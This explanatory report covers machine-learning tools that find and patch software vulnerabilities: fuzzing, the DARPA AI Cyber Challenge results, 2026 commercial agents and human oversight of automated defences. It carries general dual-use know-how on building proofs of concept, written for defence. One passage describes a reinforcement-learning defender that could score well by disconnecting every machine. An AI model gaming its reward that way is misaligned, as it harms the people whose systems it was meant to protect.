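# Automated hardening of software defences with machine learning, and human oversight of its decisions

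## What does it mean to harden software with machine learning?

Hardening means changing software or its settings so that attacks are less likely to succeed. Most of this work has been manual. Programmers look for and correct mistakes in code, administrators switch off unneeded services, and security staff watch for intruders who get in anyway. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer's instructions, now does a growing part of this work. Machine learning systems find flaws, write corrections, tighten settings and cut attackers off from a network, often faster than a person can check the result. Blocking and containing attacks is, strictly speaking, closely related to hardening rather than part of it, but the two increasingly rely on the same models. In both, somebody has to be able to supervise the machine's decisions, overrule them and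 undo the bad ones.

### From a mistake to an installed update

In an invented example, a small library reads image files for many other programs, including a mail program that shows previews of attachments. Each image file starts with a header that gives the length of the picture's caption in bytes. The programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption, but the code copies as many bytes as the header specifies, without checking that the number is 64 or less. Nobody notices the mistake for years because real captions are short.

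Strangers can send files to the mail program, so the mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to do harm. A file that declares a 5,000-byte caption makes the library write past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever data lies next to it. The mail program may crash at once, or it may crash later in an unrelated function that needed the overwritten data. The place of the crash is therefore a poor guide to the root cause (the mistake in the code that produces the failure), which here is the missing check.

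Testers look for such flaws by fuzzing, or running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. They usually add a sanitizer, which is extra code that stops the program and reports an error when, for example, the program writes outside its memory. The 5,000-byte file would serve as a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the vulnerability is real, usually by crashing the program. An exploit makes use of the vulnerability. Its author would choose the overflowing bytes so that the mail program carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing.

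The patch, a change to code meant to remove a vulnerability, might be a single line that rejects the file if its declared length exceeds 64. It protects an organisation only after the library's maintainers accept it and publish a new version, the makers of the mail program build that version into their product, and the organisation installs the result. Attackers can also use the published patch to find the vulnerability in machines that still lack the fix. Delays along this chain can be very long. DARPA (2016), the US defence research agency, gave the example of Heartbleed, a memory error that was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before its discovery in 2014 and left an estimated half million secure servers open to theft.

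A machine can now decide something at every point of the story:

| Point in the story | What a machine can decide |
|---|---|
| The programmer writes the copying code | Whether to flag the missing check or, if a model writes the code, whether to include one |
| The flaw lies undiscovered | Where to search, which inputs to try, whether a crash matters for security |
| A report reaches the maintainers | Whether the report is genuine and how urgent it is |
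| The maintainers need a patch | What to change, and whether the changed program still works |
| The update is ready | Which machines receive it first, and whether to stop if they misbehave |
| An attack arrives before the update | Whether to block the file, isolate the machine or disable the account |

### Before and after an attack gets in

*Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides security work into four stages. Prevention reduces an organisation's vulnerabilities in advance, through measures such as careful configuration, limited user privileges, testing and patching. Detection is the monitoring that raises an alert when an attack occurs. Response and recovery means finding out how far the attack has spread, removing the attacker's access and restoring the system. Active defence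 covers attempts to deceive, study or identify attackers, for instance with decoy machines.

The scheme adapts an older one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Musser and Garriott merged several of these because machine learning was then mature only in detection. Lohn, Knack and colleagues still counted five times as many applications to detection as to response when they reviewed the literature in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023).

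In the image-library story, the one-line patch is prevention. A mail gateway that refuses any image with an overlong caption is protection, since the weakness remains but the attack does not reach it. If the malicious file gets through, detection means noticing that the mail program has suddenly started issuing system commands. This is done by the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Taking the infected laptop off the network is containment, which limits the attack, and wiping and reinstalling it is recovery. Defenders can test the patch on a spare copy of the software before installing it, but they have to contain an attack based on incomplete signs, on a machine that somebody is using, while the attacker may still be at work.

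### A finding, a change, an action

Automated defences produce findings, changes and actions, and the harm from an error differs among the three. A finding is a statement, such as that a function has a flaw or that a login looks like an attack. A change alters code or settings. An action affects a live system, for example by blocking traffic or disabling an account.

A false finding wastes the time of whoever reads and discards it, which matters little once but adds up over ten thousand findings. A missed flaw has no visible effect until somebody else discovers it. A bad change can break a function, slow the program down, or leave the flaw open while everyone believes it is fixed. A developer can discard the change before release, but undoing it afterwards requires a rollback, the return of a system to its state before the change, perhaps on thousands of machines. A mistaken action takes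 effect immediately. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated hospital server in a minute, but that does not undo the hours of outage before anyone noticed. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous defences, therefore accepts autonomy only where people can interrupt the system's actions and recover from them.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes five criteria for how much freedom to give such a system: the consequence of an error, its reversibility, the time available, how easily someone can verify the output, and how exposed the decision is to an adversary. The three outputs differ about as much in verifiability as in reversibility. Anyone can check a finding that comes with a proof of concept by running the file and watching the program crash. For a patch, the same test shows only that this file no longer crashes the program. Other files still might, and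 the patch may have broken something else. It may take days of investigation to learn whether an isolated laptop was really under attack. The categories also overlap in practice, because a false finding that automatically triggers an isolation does as much harm as a false isolation.

In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, seven cyber reasoning systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities in programs they had never analysed before, with no human help during the run. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes how the winner, Mayhem, which Brumley's own company built, did this. Mayhem first generated tests that recorded each program's normal behaviour. It then made general hardening changes, which help whether or not anyone knows of a bug, and added specific safety checks around each bug it found. It replayed the tests on the altered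 versions to measure lost function and speed, then decided whether to deploy them. The organisers scored working software as well as security, so deploying a technically correct patch with more than 5 per cent overhead could be worse than leaving the flawed program in place, unless an opponent seemed to be attacking it.

### Classifiers, agents and learning by reward

The oldest learned defence is the classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. Musser and Garriott explain it with the spam filter. Engineers collect a large number of emails, label each one as spam or legitimate, and calculate for every word how likely a message containing it is to be spam. The filter then combines the probabilities of the words in a new message into a risk score and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate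 mail. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that a system wrongly treats as attacks. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If a system processes a million harmless events a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent produces a thousand false alarms daily.

Spam filters learn from labelled examples, so they recognise messages that resemble past attacks. Anomaly detectors learn what is normal on a network and flag departures from it. They can in principle catch new attacks, but they also flag harmless changes. Musser and Garriott recall that such systems became much less useful in 2020, when millions of employees suddenly began working from home.

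A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including program code. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it use tools in a loop. The model outputs the name of a tool and instructions for using it, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. An agent working on the image library might read the header code, write a file with a 5,000-byte caption, run the library on that file under a sanitizer, see the crash, add the missing check and rerun the tests.

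Supervising an agent is a different job from checking a classifier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a classifier gives its supervisor one output to judge, whereas an agent generates intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before deployment leaves gaps.

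In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, usually in a simulation, and receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did. Over many rounds, it shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. Musser and Garriott describe an experiment in which a defending agent, with imperfect knowledge of the attacker's actions, could restore suspect machines to factory settings. Each restoration carried a penalty, and the agent learned when restoring a machine was worth it.

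Simulations of this kind have been far simpler than real networks. In one public competition that Lohn and colleagues examined, the network had thirteen computers and the defender had 158 possible actions. The winning entry considered only 36 of them. A system may also learn a trivial shortcut to its reward, as Rhode (2023) warns in *AI for Security*. A defender that lost points only for infections could score very well by disconnecting every machine.

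### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms, long used in the debate about autonomous weapons, describe the role people play in automated decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), weapons that select and attack targets under an operator who can override them (human on the loop), and weapons that need no human input (human out of the loop). An override is a person's decision to stop, change or reverse an automated system's decision.

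Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a sharper distinction based on whether the process can produce a decision without a human. A human in the loop must contribute before there is any decision, while a human on the loop can stop or redirect a process that runs by default. Suppose a defence system selects the infected laptop for isolation while the analyst on duty is at lunch. If the analyst has to approve the isolation first, the laptop stays connected and the attacker keeps working. A system that acts by default would take the laptop offline, whether or not that was the right decision. Older scales of "levels of automation" place approval and veto on adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux treat them as different kinds of role.

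Some automated systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake. A person can still set the brake's limits in advance, and in other systems can review the logs afterwards and adjust later behaviour. Baum and Laux count both as forms of being on the loop, though neither changes the decision being made at the time. Human Rights Watch was stricter and treated a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. The stricter reading seems safer for security products, because "human on the loop" can otherwise include someone who only reads the logs the next day.

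The same system can involve people differently at different steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of instructions for running agents in loops and finds human approval in 36 per cent of them, concentrated on actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect a live system. It recommends requiring a human check for irreversible steps but not for routine ones.

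### From spam filters to agents

Early spam filters used lists of known bad addresses and suspicious words, and they often blocked legitimate mail. Classifiers began replacing these lists in the early 2000s, and today's filters descend from those classifiers, as Musser and Garriott show. Antivirus products changed in a similar way. They first matched files against known sequences of bytes, which failed against viruses that alter their own code each time they spread. In 1996, researchers at IBM began trying neural networks on one class of virus. For roughly two decades, machine learning in security was mostly used to sort the harmful from the harmless, while people or hand-written rules determined what happened next. Rhode found that commercial response products still worked this way in 2023, and attributed this to the fear that a learned response would unexpectedly interrupt the business.

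Automatic repair developed separately, and at first almost without machine learning. Mayhem won $2 million in the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), a contest between machines, where it found 67 per cent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 per cent by symbolic execution, which works out logically what input would drive a program down a given path. It then finished last of fifteen in a contest against human teams, though Brumley notes that it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days. The Cyber Grand Challenge used custom-made programs, whereas in its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, systems with language models worked on real open-source software, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) recount in *SoK*. Forecasts in the years between were cautious. Musser and Garriott expected incremental gains "barring additional breakthroughs", and Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous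 cyber defence in operational use in 2023 and thought it years away. Language models proved to be the breakthrough, and in July 2026 Ghanem described models of one family writing application code, defending it and probing it for flaws. In October *SecODD* reported that security operations centres were beginning to hand detection, triage and containment to agents.

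## How do automated systems find and patch vulnerabilities?

Systems that find and patch vulnerabilities mostly look for an input that makes a program fail, trace the failure to a mistake in the code, change the code and test the result. The most detailed public evidence on how well this works comes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues had the source code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database of results. One of those colleagues, Taesoo Kim, also worked on the winning system, so the group's judgements of rival designs deserve some caution, but the scores come from the organisers. The companies that released similar products in 2026 have published much less.

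### Fuzzing

To test a library, a fuzzer needs a harness, a short program that passes a block of bytes to one of the library's functions. For the image library in the earlier example, the harness would pass the bytes to the function that opens an image. The fuzzer starts with a few sample files, called seeds, and runs the harness on altered copies of them, often thousands of times a second.

The library rejects most altered files at its first check. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets further by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. If a changed byte makes the library run a line that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer saves the new file and keeps altering it. Otherwise it discards the file. The saved files gradually reach deeper into the library's code. One has a valid header, a later one has a caption, and eventually one has a caption that is too long. The sanitizer then stops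 the program at the faulty write and prints a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led there.

The flaws the fuzzer can find depend on the sanitizer. The most common sanitizer detects memory errors such as the overlong caption, but it misses arithmetic overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The competition's organisers planted such an overflow in the video decoder dav1d, and only one of the seven systems, Buttercup, handled it. Another planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run of the same input, so systems that ran each input once threw away valid proofs of concept.

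Google has run fuzzers on open-source projects since 2016 through a free service called OSS-Fuzz, which has reported tens of thousands of bugs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that almost none of its reports are false, since each comes with a crash that anyone can reproduce. However, fuzzing requires someone to write harnesses, although Google has used language models for part of that work since 2023. Fuzzers also do badly with inputs that have to obey strict rules. For instance, changing a random byte in a compressed file usually makes it impossible to decompress, so the code that would process the decompressed data never runs.

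### How language models help the search

A language model can read the code that parses a file and write a file that the code will accept. Six of the seven finalists used models in this way to produce seeds for their fuzzers. The model usually wrote a short Python script that generated the file, probably because a script can calculate lengths and checksums that the model would get wrong if it wrote the bytes itself. The finalists did this at the start of a run, and several did it again when the fuzzer got stuck. The system would then show the model a check that no input had passed and ask for an input that would pass it. Three of the systems also had models write generators or grammars for a file format, which a fuzzer can use to make any number of valid files.

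Five finalists had models build the proof of concept (PoC) directly. In most of these systems, a model or a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) first flags suspicious places in the code, known as bug candidates. Many candidates are not real bugs, so the system has to filter them. RoboDuck had a model classify each candidate and used the probability the model assigned to its answer as a measure of confidence, which takes little compute. Artiphishell took a weighted vote among several tools and models.

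An agent with access to the code, and often to a debugger, then tries to use a surviving candidate to crash the program. Some systems split this task between two agents. In the image library, the candidate would be the line that copies the caption. One agent would produce a valid image with a ten-byte caption to show that the line is reachable, and the other would raise the declared length to 5,000.

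The two routes help each other even when one of them fails. An agent's file that reaches the suspect line without crashing the program is a good seed for the fuzzer, which may need only a few more changes to cause a crash. The fuzzer's coverage data show an agent how far its attempts got, and the fuzzer may already have an input that reaches the right function. Five finalists passed their models' output to their fuzzers. Three of them, including Atlantis and RoboDuck, also passed information from the fuzzers back to the models.

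The finalists together found 22 planted vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing missed when Zhang and colleagues later tested it. Nearly all the finalists ran a similar fuzzer, so the language models probably account for most of these finds. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, used almost nothing besides ordinary parallel fuzzing and language models, and it still found several of them. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that identified the recently changed lines, at most about 1,400, so the system did not have to search a whole project. Triggering others required a well-formed PDF or spreadsheet, or text in a particular encoding.

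Models did badly when an input had to pass through exact calculations to trigger a flaw. For two flaws planted in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the input had to go through encryption and bit-shifting steps first. No system found these flaws, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models need tools to check such arithmetic.

A search of this kind also produces far more crashes than vulnerabilities, so the system has to work out which crashes come from the same flaw. All the finalists did this by comparing features of the crash, such as the stack trace. This method can merge separate flaws or count the same flaw many times. The proxy program shadowsocks contained five separate overflows in one long function, which differed only by line number, and several systems merged them. Lacrosse generated more than 1,200 PoCs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources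 and crashed.

### From a crash to a patch

The finalists all used the same basic loop for patching. The system analyses the crash, writes a patch and tests it. If a test fails, the system returns the error message to the model for another attempt. Once a patch passes, the system checks whether it duplicates an earlier one and then submits it.

Four of the seven systems had a separate agent for root-cause analysis, meant to stop the patch-writing model from patching only the place where the program crashed. In the image library, the crash may occur in a function that draws borders and uses the overwritten memory. An extra check in that function would stop the crash without fixing the overflow. Several PoCs for the same flaw (Buttercup used up to fifteen) make the analysis easier, because the agent can look for what they have in common.

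To write the patch, the model receives the crash report and can search the code for related functions. Some systems also gave the model values from a debugger, the bytes of the PoC or general advice for the type of flaw. Buttercup had an agent whose only job was to examine failed attempts and recommend what to try next.

The systems check each patch in several ways, though a patch can pass every check and still be wrong. The patched program must first compile and no longer crash on the PoC. Six systems also ran the project's own tests, and three used a language model to judge whether the patch addressed the flaw. Artiphishell fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to see whether a slightly different input still triggered the flaw, and FuzzingBrain did so for 25 seconds when it had no PoC.

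Systems can produce duplicate patches because one patch can stop many crashes. If the fuzzer has saved a dozen files with overlong captions, a system that writes a patch for each will send the maintainers twelve versions of the same one-line check. To avoid this, four finalists tested each patch against all their PoCs and calculated the smallest set that stopped every crash. They also had to decide how long to wait before submitting, since a later PoC might change which patches were needed. Atlantis and Buttercup submitted immediately, while Artiphishell held its patches for at least an hour.

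RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also wrote patches for flaws they could not trigger. This makes sense when a mistake is easy to see in the code but hard to reach with an input. It is also risky, because there is no crash to replay. All three limited the number of such patches and delayed them. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if its PoC-based patches had been succeeding.

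### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

The three prize-winning systems used these techniques in quite different ways.

Atlantis came from Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Its designers assumed that different methods succeed on different bugs, so they included any method that added something. Several bug-finding modules ran independently and shared their inputs. Atlantis had eight patching agents, six built by the team and two general coding agents, Aider and SWE-Agent, and it accepted the first valid patch from any of them. It was also the only finalist to use a model that its team had trained further, in this case to find the code relevant to a crash.

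The security company Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to follow a sequence of steps set in advance and to call a language model only where conventional tools were not good enough. The company avoided the most expensive reasoning models, on the theory that a cheaper one is sufficient if each subtask is small and well defined. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup made more than 100,000 model requests during the final and produced the largest patch of the competition, at over 300 lines. The company has since released a version that runs on a laptop.

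RoboDuck, from the US and South Korean company Theori, left far more of the decisions to the models. It was built around a list of bug candidates. Agents added candidates, filtered them, tried to build PoCs for them and wrote the patches. RoboDuck also checked outside bug reports against this list. The patching agent could ask a second agent about the code, so that the details of the search didn't take up the patching agent's limited context.

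| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Many independent methods at once | Fixed workflow with mid-tier models | Agents working through bug candidates |
| Patching | Eight alternative agents | Specialised agents for analysis, writing and reflection | One agent that can consult another about the code |
| PoCs replayed before submission | All | Up to 15 per sanitizer | All |
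| Share of patches that were accurate | 83.8% | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Spending on computing and models | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

The final scores are a poor guide to which approach is best, because Buttercup and RoboDuck both stopped working partway through. The Java results are a fairer comparison, since the organisers released nearly all the Java vulnerabilities early, while most systems were still running. RoboDuck scored highest for finding vulnerabilities in Java, with 31.6 points to 27.0 for Atlantis and 21.3 for Buttercup. Atlantis led in patching them, with 57.5 points to RoboDuck's 49.8. Even this comparison is unfair to Atlantis, which failed on every task from one of the largest Java projects. Still, the results suggest that relying on agents helped RoboDuck find bugs.

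### The AI Cyber Challenge final

The final ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody was allowed to touch the systems. Each of the seven teams, selected from 42 in a semifinal a year earlier, had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in versions of real open-source software written in C and Java, from a photo-metadata library of 16,000 lines to the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. Tasks covering a whole project lasted twelve hours, and those covering a single recent change lasted six.

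According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). Early press reports gave 77 and 61 per cent because DARPA had at first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities. One sentence in the corrected announcement still describes the 68 per cent as a share of the vulnerabilities found, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched about 80 per cent of those they found. Buttercup, which came second, found 28 and patched 19 on its own.

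In the semifinal, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25 per cent. The improvement is large, but the semifinal rules were also stricter. The systems ran in a tightly restricted environment and could submit patches only for vulnerabilities they had found themselves.

The finalists also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who later worked from the full database, count 25 vulnerabilities and 12 patches. Most of those in Java made a program run out of memory or make nested function calls until it failed. This can take a service offline but does not normally let an attacker take control.

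The average patch took 45 minutes, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per competition task but did not define a task. A cost per patch is easier to interpret. According to Trail of Bits, Buttercup spent $39,600 and produced 19 successful patches, which is about $2,100 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

### How the scoring worked

The organisers wanted to reward whatever would help a software maintainer. A PoC earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, the three-to-one weighting that DARPA (2025) had announced in March. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A correct verdict on an outside bug report earned up to 1 point. Teams could also submit a bundle, which linked a PoC, a patch and a bug report for the same vulnerability. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and a wrong one lost as many points as it would have gained if correct.

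Suppose a system submits a PoC and a patch six hours into a twelve-hour task. Each is worth three quarters of its full value, so the PoC earns 1.5 points and the patch 4.5. Linking the two correctly adds half their sum, another 3 points, for a total of 9. If the patch is for a different vulnerability, the link subtracts 3 points instead.

The total for each task was then multiplied by an accuracy factor. If *r* is the share of scored submissions that were accurate, the factor is

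1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A system with 90 per cent accuracy loses almost none of its points. The loss is 6 per cent at 50 per cent accuracy, 13 per cent at 40 per cent, and 41 per cent at 20 per cent. The scoring therefore let teams experiment but discouraged them from submitting large numbers of guesses.

Some failures did not count as inaccurate. Duplicate PoCs were neutral because extra examples help to test a patch, so every team submitted PoCs as fast as it could. A patch that broke the project's tests was also neutral, because a maintainer's test system would catch it. But a patch counted against the team if it did not compile, did not stop any of the crashes or repeated another patch. The organisers tested each patch against their own PoCs and those from all the teams, which was a much harder test than any system could give its own work.

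### Why stability and accuracy decided the result

Atlantis won with nearly 80 per cent more points than Buttercup. It was already ahead by the end of the second of seven phases, but it gained most of its lead later, after its closest rivals had stopped. The organisers' logs show no activity from Buttercup after the third phase, or from RoboDuck after the fourth. Many of the later tasks were not difficult to search, because the organisers had used flaws that a fuzzer could find. They wanted to see how the systems handled patches and duplicates.

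BugBuster ranked lower overall but earned 70.1 points for PoCs, more than any system except Atlantis. It got only 14.2 for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Atlantis also had trouble with Wireshark, where compiling the program used up most of the 30 minutes it allowed for each vulnerability.

Buttercup beat RoboDuck to second place because its submissions were more accurate. RoboDuck had about 227 points before penalties and Buttercup had 220, but RoboDuck lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions while Buttercup lost 0.6. Second prize was worth $1.5 million more than third. Most of RoboDuck's bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, which looks more like a fault in its submission strategy than a general inability to write patches.

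To see how hard the 63 vulnerabilities were, Zhang and colleagues later ran some basic tools on them. An ordinary parallel fuzzer, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours, found 34 in at least one of three runs. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the inputs have more structure and many of the flaws cause a hang or exhaust memory.

For patching, Claude Code, a general coding agent with no special security features, received each PoC and its crash report. It produced a correct patch for 33 of the 63, as judged by two human reviewers, and the model use cost about $120 in total. A simple agent designed for security patches correctly patched 31.

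These tools had a much easier task than the finalists. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, and the patching agents did not have to find the flaws. They also did not have to divide their time among dozens of tasks. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied such basic techniques, but did so reliably for the whole 143 hours, would have finished in the top three. The basic agents could patch nine vulnerabilities that all seven finalists failed to patch, while the finalists patched 16 that the basic agents could not. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models would probably raise the baseline.

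Neither the finalists nor the basic agents produced a working patch for seven of the Java vulnerabilities. Four of these were infinite loops, which make a program hang, so the model has no crash location to start from.

### The products of 2026

Unlike the competition entries, the systems now available propose patches that a person then accepts or rejects. These systems differ from one another in what counts as evidence that a flaw is real.

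Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender as a research project in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the previous six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, notes that the research version also worked preventively, rewriting old code to remove whole classes of vulnerability.

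Google released a preview of CodeMender for businesses in July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes three stages. CodeMender first scans the code for likely flaws. It then builds an exploit and runs it in an isolated environment to see whether the flaw is real. Finally, it writes and tests a patch. It uses a language model a second time to check that the patch does not disrupt the application. The developer sees the proposed change and must approve it before it enters the code.

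According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the CodeMender agent runs on Google's servers, while a client program on the customer's machine compiles the code, runs the tests and sends the agent only the files or snippets it needs. Customers can also skip the scan and import findings from another tool.

In November, while CodeMender was still in preview, Google added an option to run exploits in a separate virtual machine, along with human checks before the tool writes local files or runs commands. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, quotes a manager at the defence company Thales, whose early evaluation showed "the potential" to cut the time needed to discover vulnerabilities by over 95 per cent. This is a customer's estimate of a possible saving, and it does not cover the quality of the patches.

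Since July, Google has also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, in an arrangement much like the competition pipeline. The fuzzer supplies a confirmed crash, and CodeMender looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The service then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. For now it covers only memory errors in C and C++. Kilian and Ingram argue that fuzzing remains necessary because scanners that rely on agents alone often produce many false reports and cost too much to run continuously on a large project. They also acknowledge that many maintainers have received machine-written patches that took more work to review than they were worth. During the trial period, Google engineers read every patch before a maintainer sees it, and the service sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code.

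When a customer connects a project, OpenAI's Codex Security first writes a threat model, a plain-language description of what the program does, what it trusts and where outsiders can send it data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this first analysis can take several days. Developers can correct the document, for instance to mark a component as especially sensitive. The tool then checks the project's history and each new commit (a recorded change to the code), tries to reproduce likely flaws in an isolated environment, and proposes patches for a person to inspect. OpenAI recommends using it alongside conventional static analysis, which still offers broader, predictable coverage.

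Codex Security began as a private trial under the name Aardvark, and OpenAI opened it to paying customers in March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that over 30 days of the trial, the system scanned 1.2 million commits and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 of high severity. It also reports that false findings fell by more than half during the trial, which is hard to interpret without the starting rate. By June the system had scanned 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. SecurityBrief UK repeats OpenAI's count of more than 70,000 findings that human reviewers had marked as fixed and over 500,000 that the system had automatically judged to be fixed. The second count is weaker evidence because it relies on the system's own judgement, and neither count shows how many of the fixes were patches that Codex Security wrote.

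OpenAI also offers approved security teams a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can check whether an attacker could reach a piece of code, test a suspected flaw and prepare the evidence for a reviewer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models must reproduce known vulnerabilities. It scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym and 69.8 per cent on SEC-bench Pro. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, has found new flaws in heavily tested software. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine them to corrupt memory and break out of one of V8's protective barriers. Human researchers confirmed both flaws before OpenAI reported them to Google.

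GitHub's Agentic Autofix, in public preview since July 2026, starts from an existing alert, usually from a static analyser such as GitHub's CodeQL. A developer assigns the alert to the agent, which reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the analysis to check whether the alert is gone. If it isn't, the agent tries again. It then opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers can discuss, edit or reject. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) gives the usual time as two to four minutes. GitHub's older tool, Copilot Autofix, only suggested a change and did not run this loop.

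Rerunning the analyser is a weaker test of a fix than replaying a crash. Static analysers match patterns in code, so a fix can remove the pattern without removing the danger, and the original alert may have been false. But rerunning the analyser works for flaws that do not cause a crash, such as a web page that puts a user's text straight into a database command. According to Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice-president interviewed for *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (Zorz, 2026), the agent also runs the project's tests.

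Oliveira says that customers fixed their backlog of alerts at four times the rate of teams without the tool, but that figure comes from the earlier version, which only made suggestions. GitHub believes Autofix saved 1.5 million hours of security review in 2025, but that figure also predates the agent.

Similar tools are arriving quickly. Microsoft has a version of Copilot Autofix for its Azure DevOps platform in limited preview, which also has an agent write the fix and open a pull request (Microsoft, *Copilot Autofix for code scanning*). In July 2026 OpenAI published the source code of its command-line tool for Codex Security but kept control of access to the scanner itself. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as competition with Anthropic's Claude Security. Google likewise limits a security-trained version of its Gemini model to governments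 and selected partners, because a model good at finding and testing flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

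## How can anyone tell whether a machine-written patch is correct?

A patch can stop the original proof of concept (PoC) from crashing the program and still be wrong. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby.

### A crash far from the mistake

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the Ruby code into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. The two have to agree on how to pass arguments, the values a function works on. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each in its own slot. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them all into an array and puts the array in a single slot.

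The mistake is in how the compiler counts arguments. Some assignments need two extra slots, one for a keyword argument and one for the assigned value, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones, which makes 15 in total. One line of the compiler sets this limit correctly, but a later line tests for 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler therefore leaves everything unpacked. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments, so it treats an ordinary value as the address of an array and reads memory it should not touch. The compiler has finished by then, so the crash report lists only virtual machine functions.

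mruby's developers corrected the test in the compiler. An AI agent given the same bug added a check in the virtual machine, just where the program crashed, to make sure that the value really was an array. The PoC assigned a value to part of a string, and it no longer crashed. But a similar assignment to part of an array still did, because the virtual machine reads those arguments in another routine, which the agent had not changed. The patch also failed without any crash. If the first argument happened to be a real array, it passed the new check, and the virtual machine unpacked it as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then calculated a wrong answer and reported no error.

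### What a correct patch has to do

The agent's patch left other ways to trigger the flaw and left the program giving wrong answers. Shen and colleagues turn these failures into two conditions. Here, *V* is the flawed program, *R* is the same program with a correct fix, and *A* is the program with the patch under test.

- Security: for every input that triggers the flaw in *V*, *A* runs without a sanitizer error.
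- Intended behaviour: for every input that *R* accepts, *A* runs without a sanitizer error and gives the same output as *R*.

A patch has to meet both conditions. Deleting string assignment from mruby would stop every attack through that feature, and leaving the program unpatched would preserve nearly all of its behaviour, but neither would be a correct fix. Under the first condition, the patched program may either reject a malicious input or process it safely. The second compares *A* with *R*, not with *V*, because a correct fix often changes what the program does. For example, once mruby's compiler is fixed, a call with 13 ordinary arguments returns a proper result instead of crashing.

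Nobody can run every possible input, so a test covers only a sample. Outside a benchmark, there is also no correct fix *R* to compare the patch with, since a project that already had one would not need a patch.

### Patches from memory

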